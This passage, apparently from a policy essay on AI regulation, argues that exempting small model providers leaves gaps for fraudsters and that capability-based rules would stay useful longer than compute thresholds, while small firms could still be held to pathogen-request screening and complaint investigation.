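Those exemptions leave a gap, because a fraudster can choose a provider that nobody inspects. The gap grows as training becomes cheaper and small companies become able to build models that would have counted as dangerous a few years earlier. Rules based on what a model can do would stay useful longer than rules based on how much computing went into it. Small providers can fairly ask for shorter forms and free help with testing, but they have a much weaker case for being excused from screening requests for a pathogen or investigating a customer after thirty people have complained.
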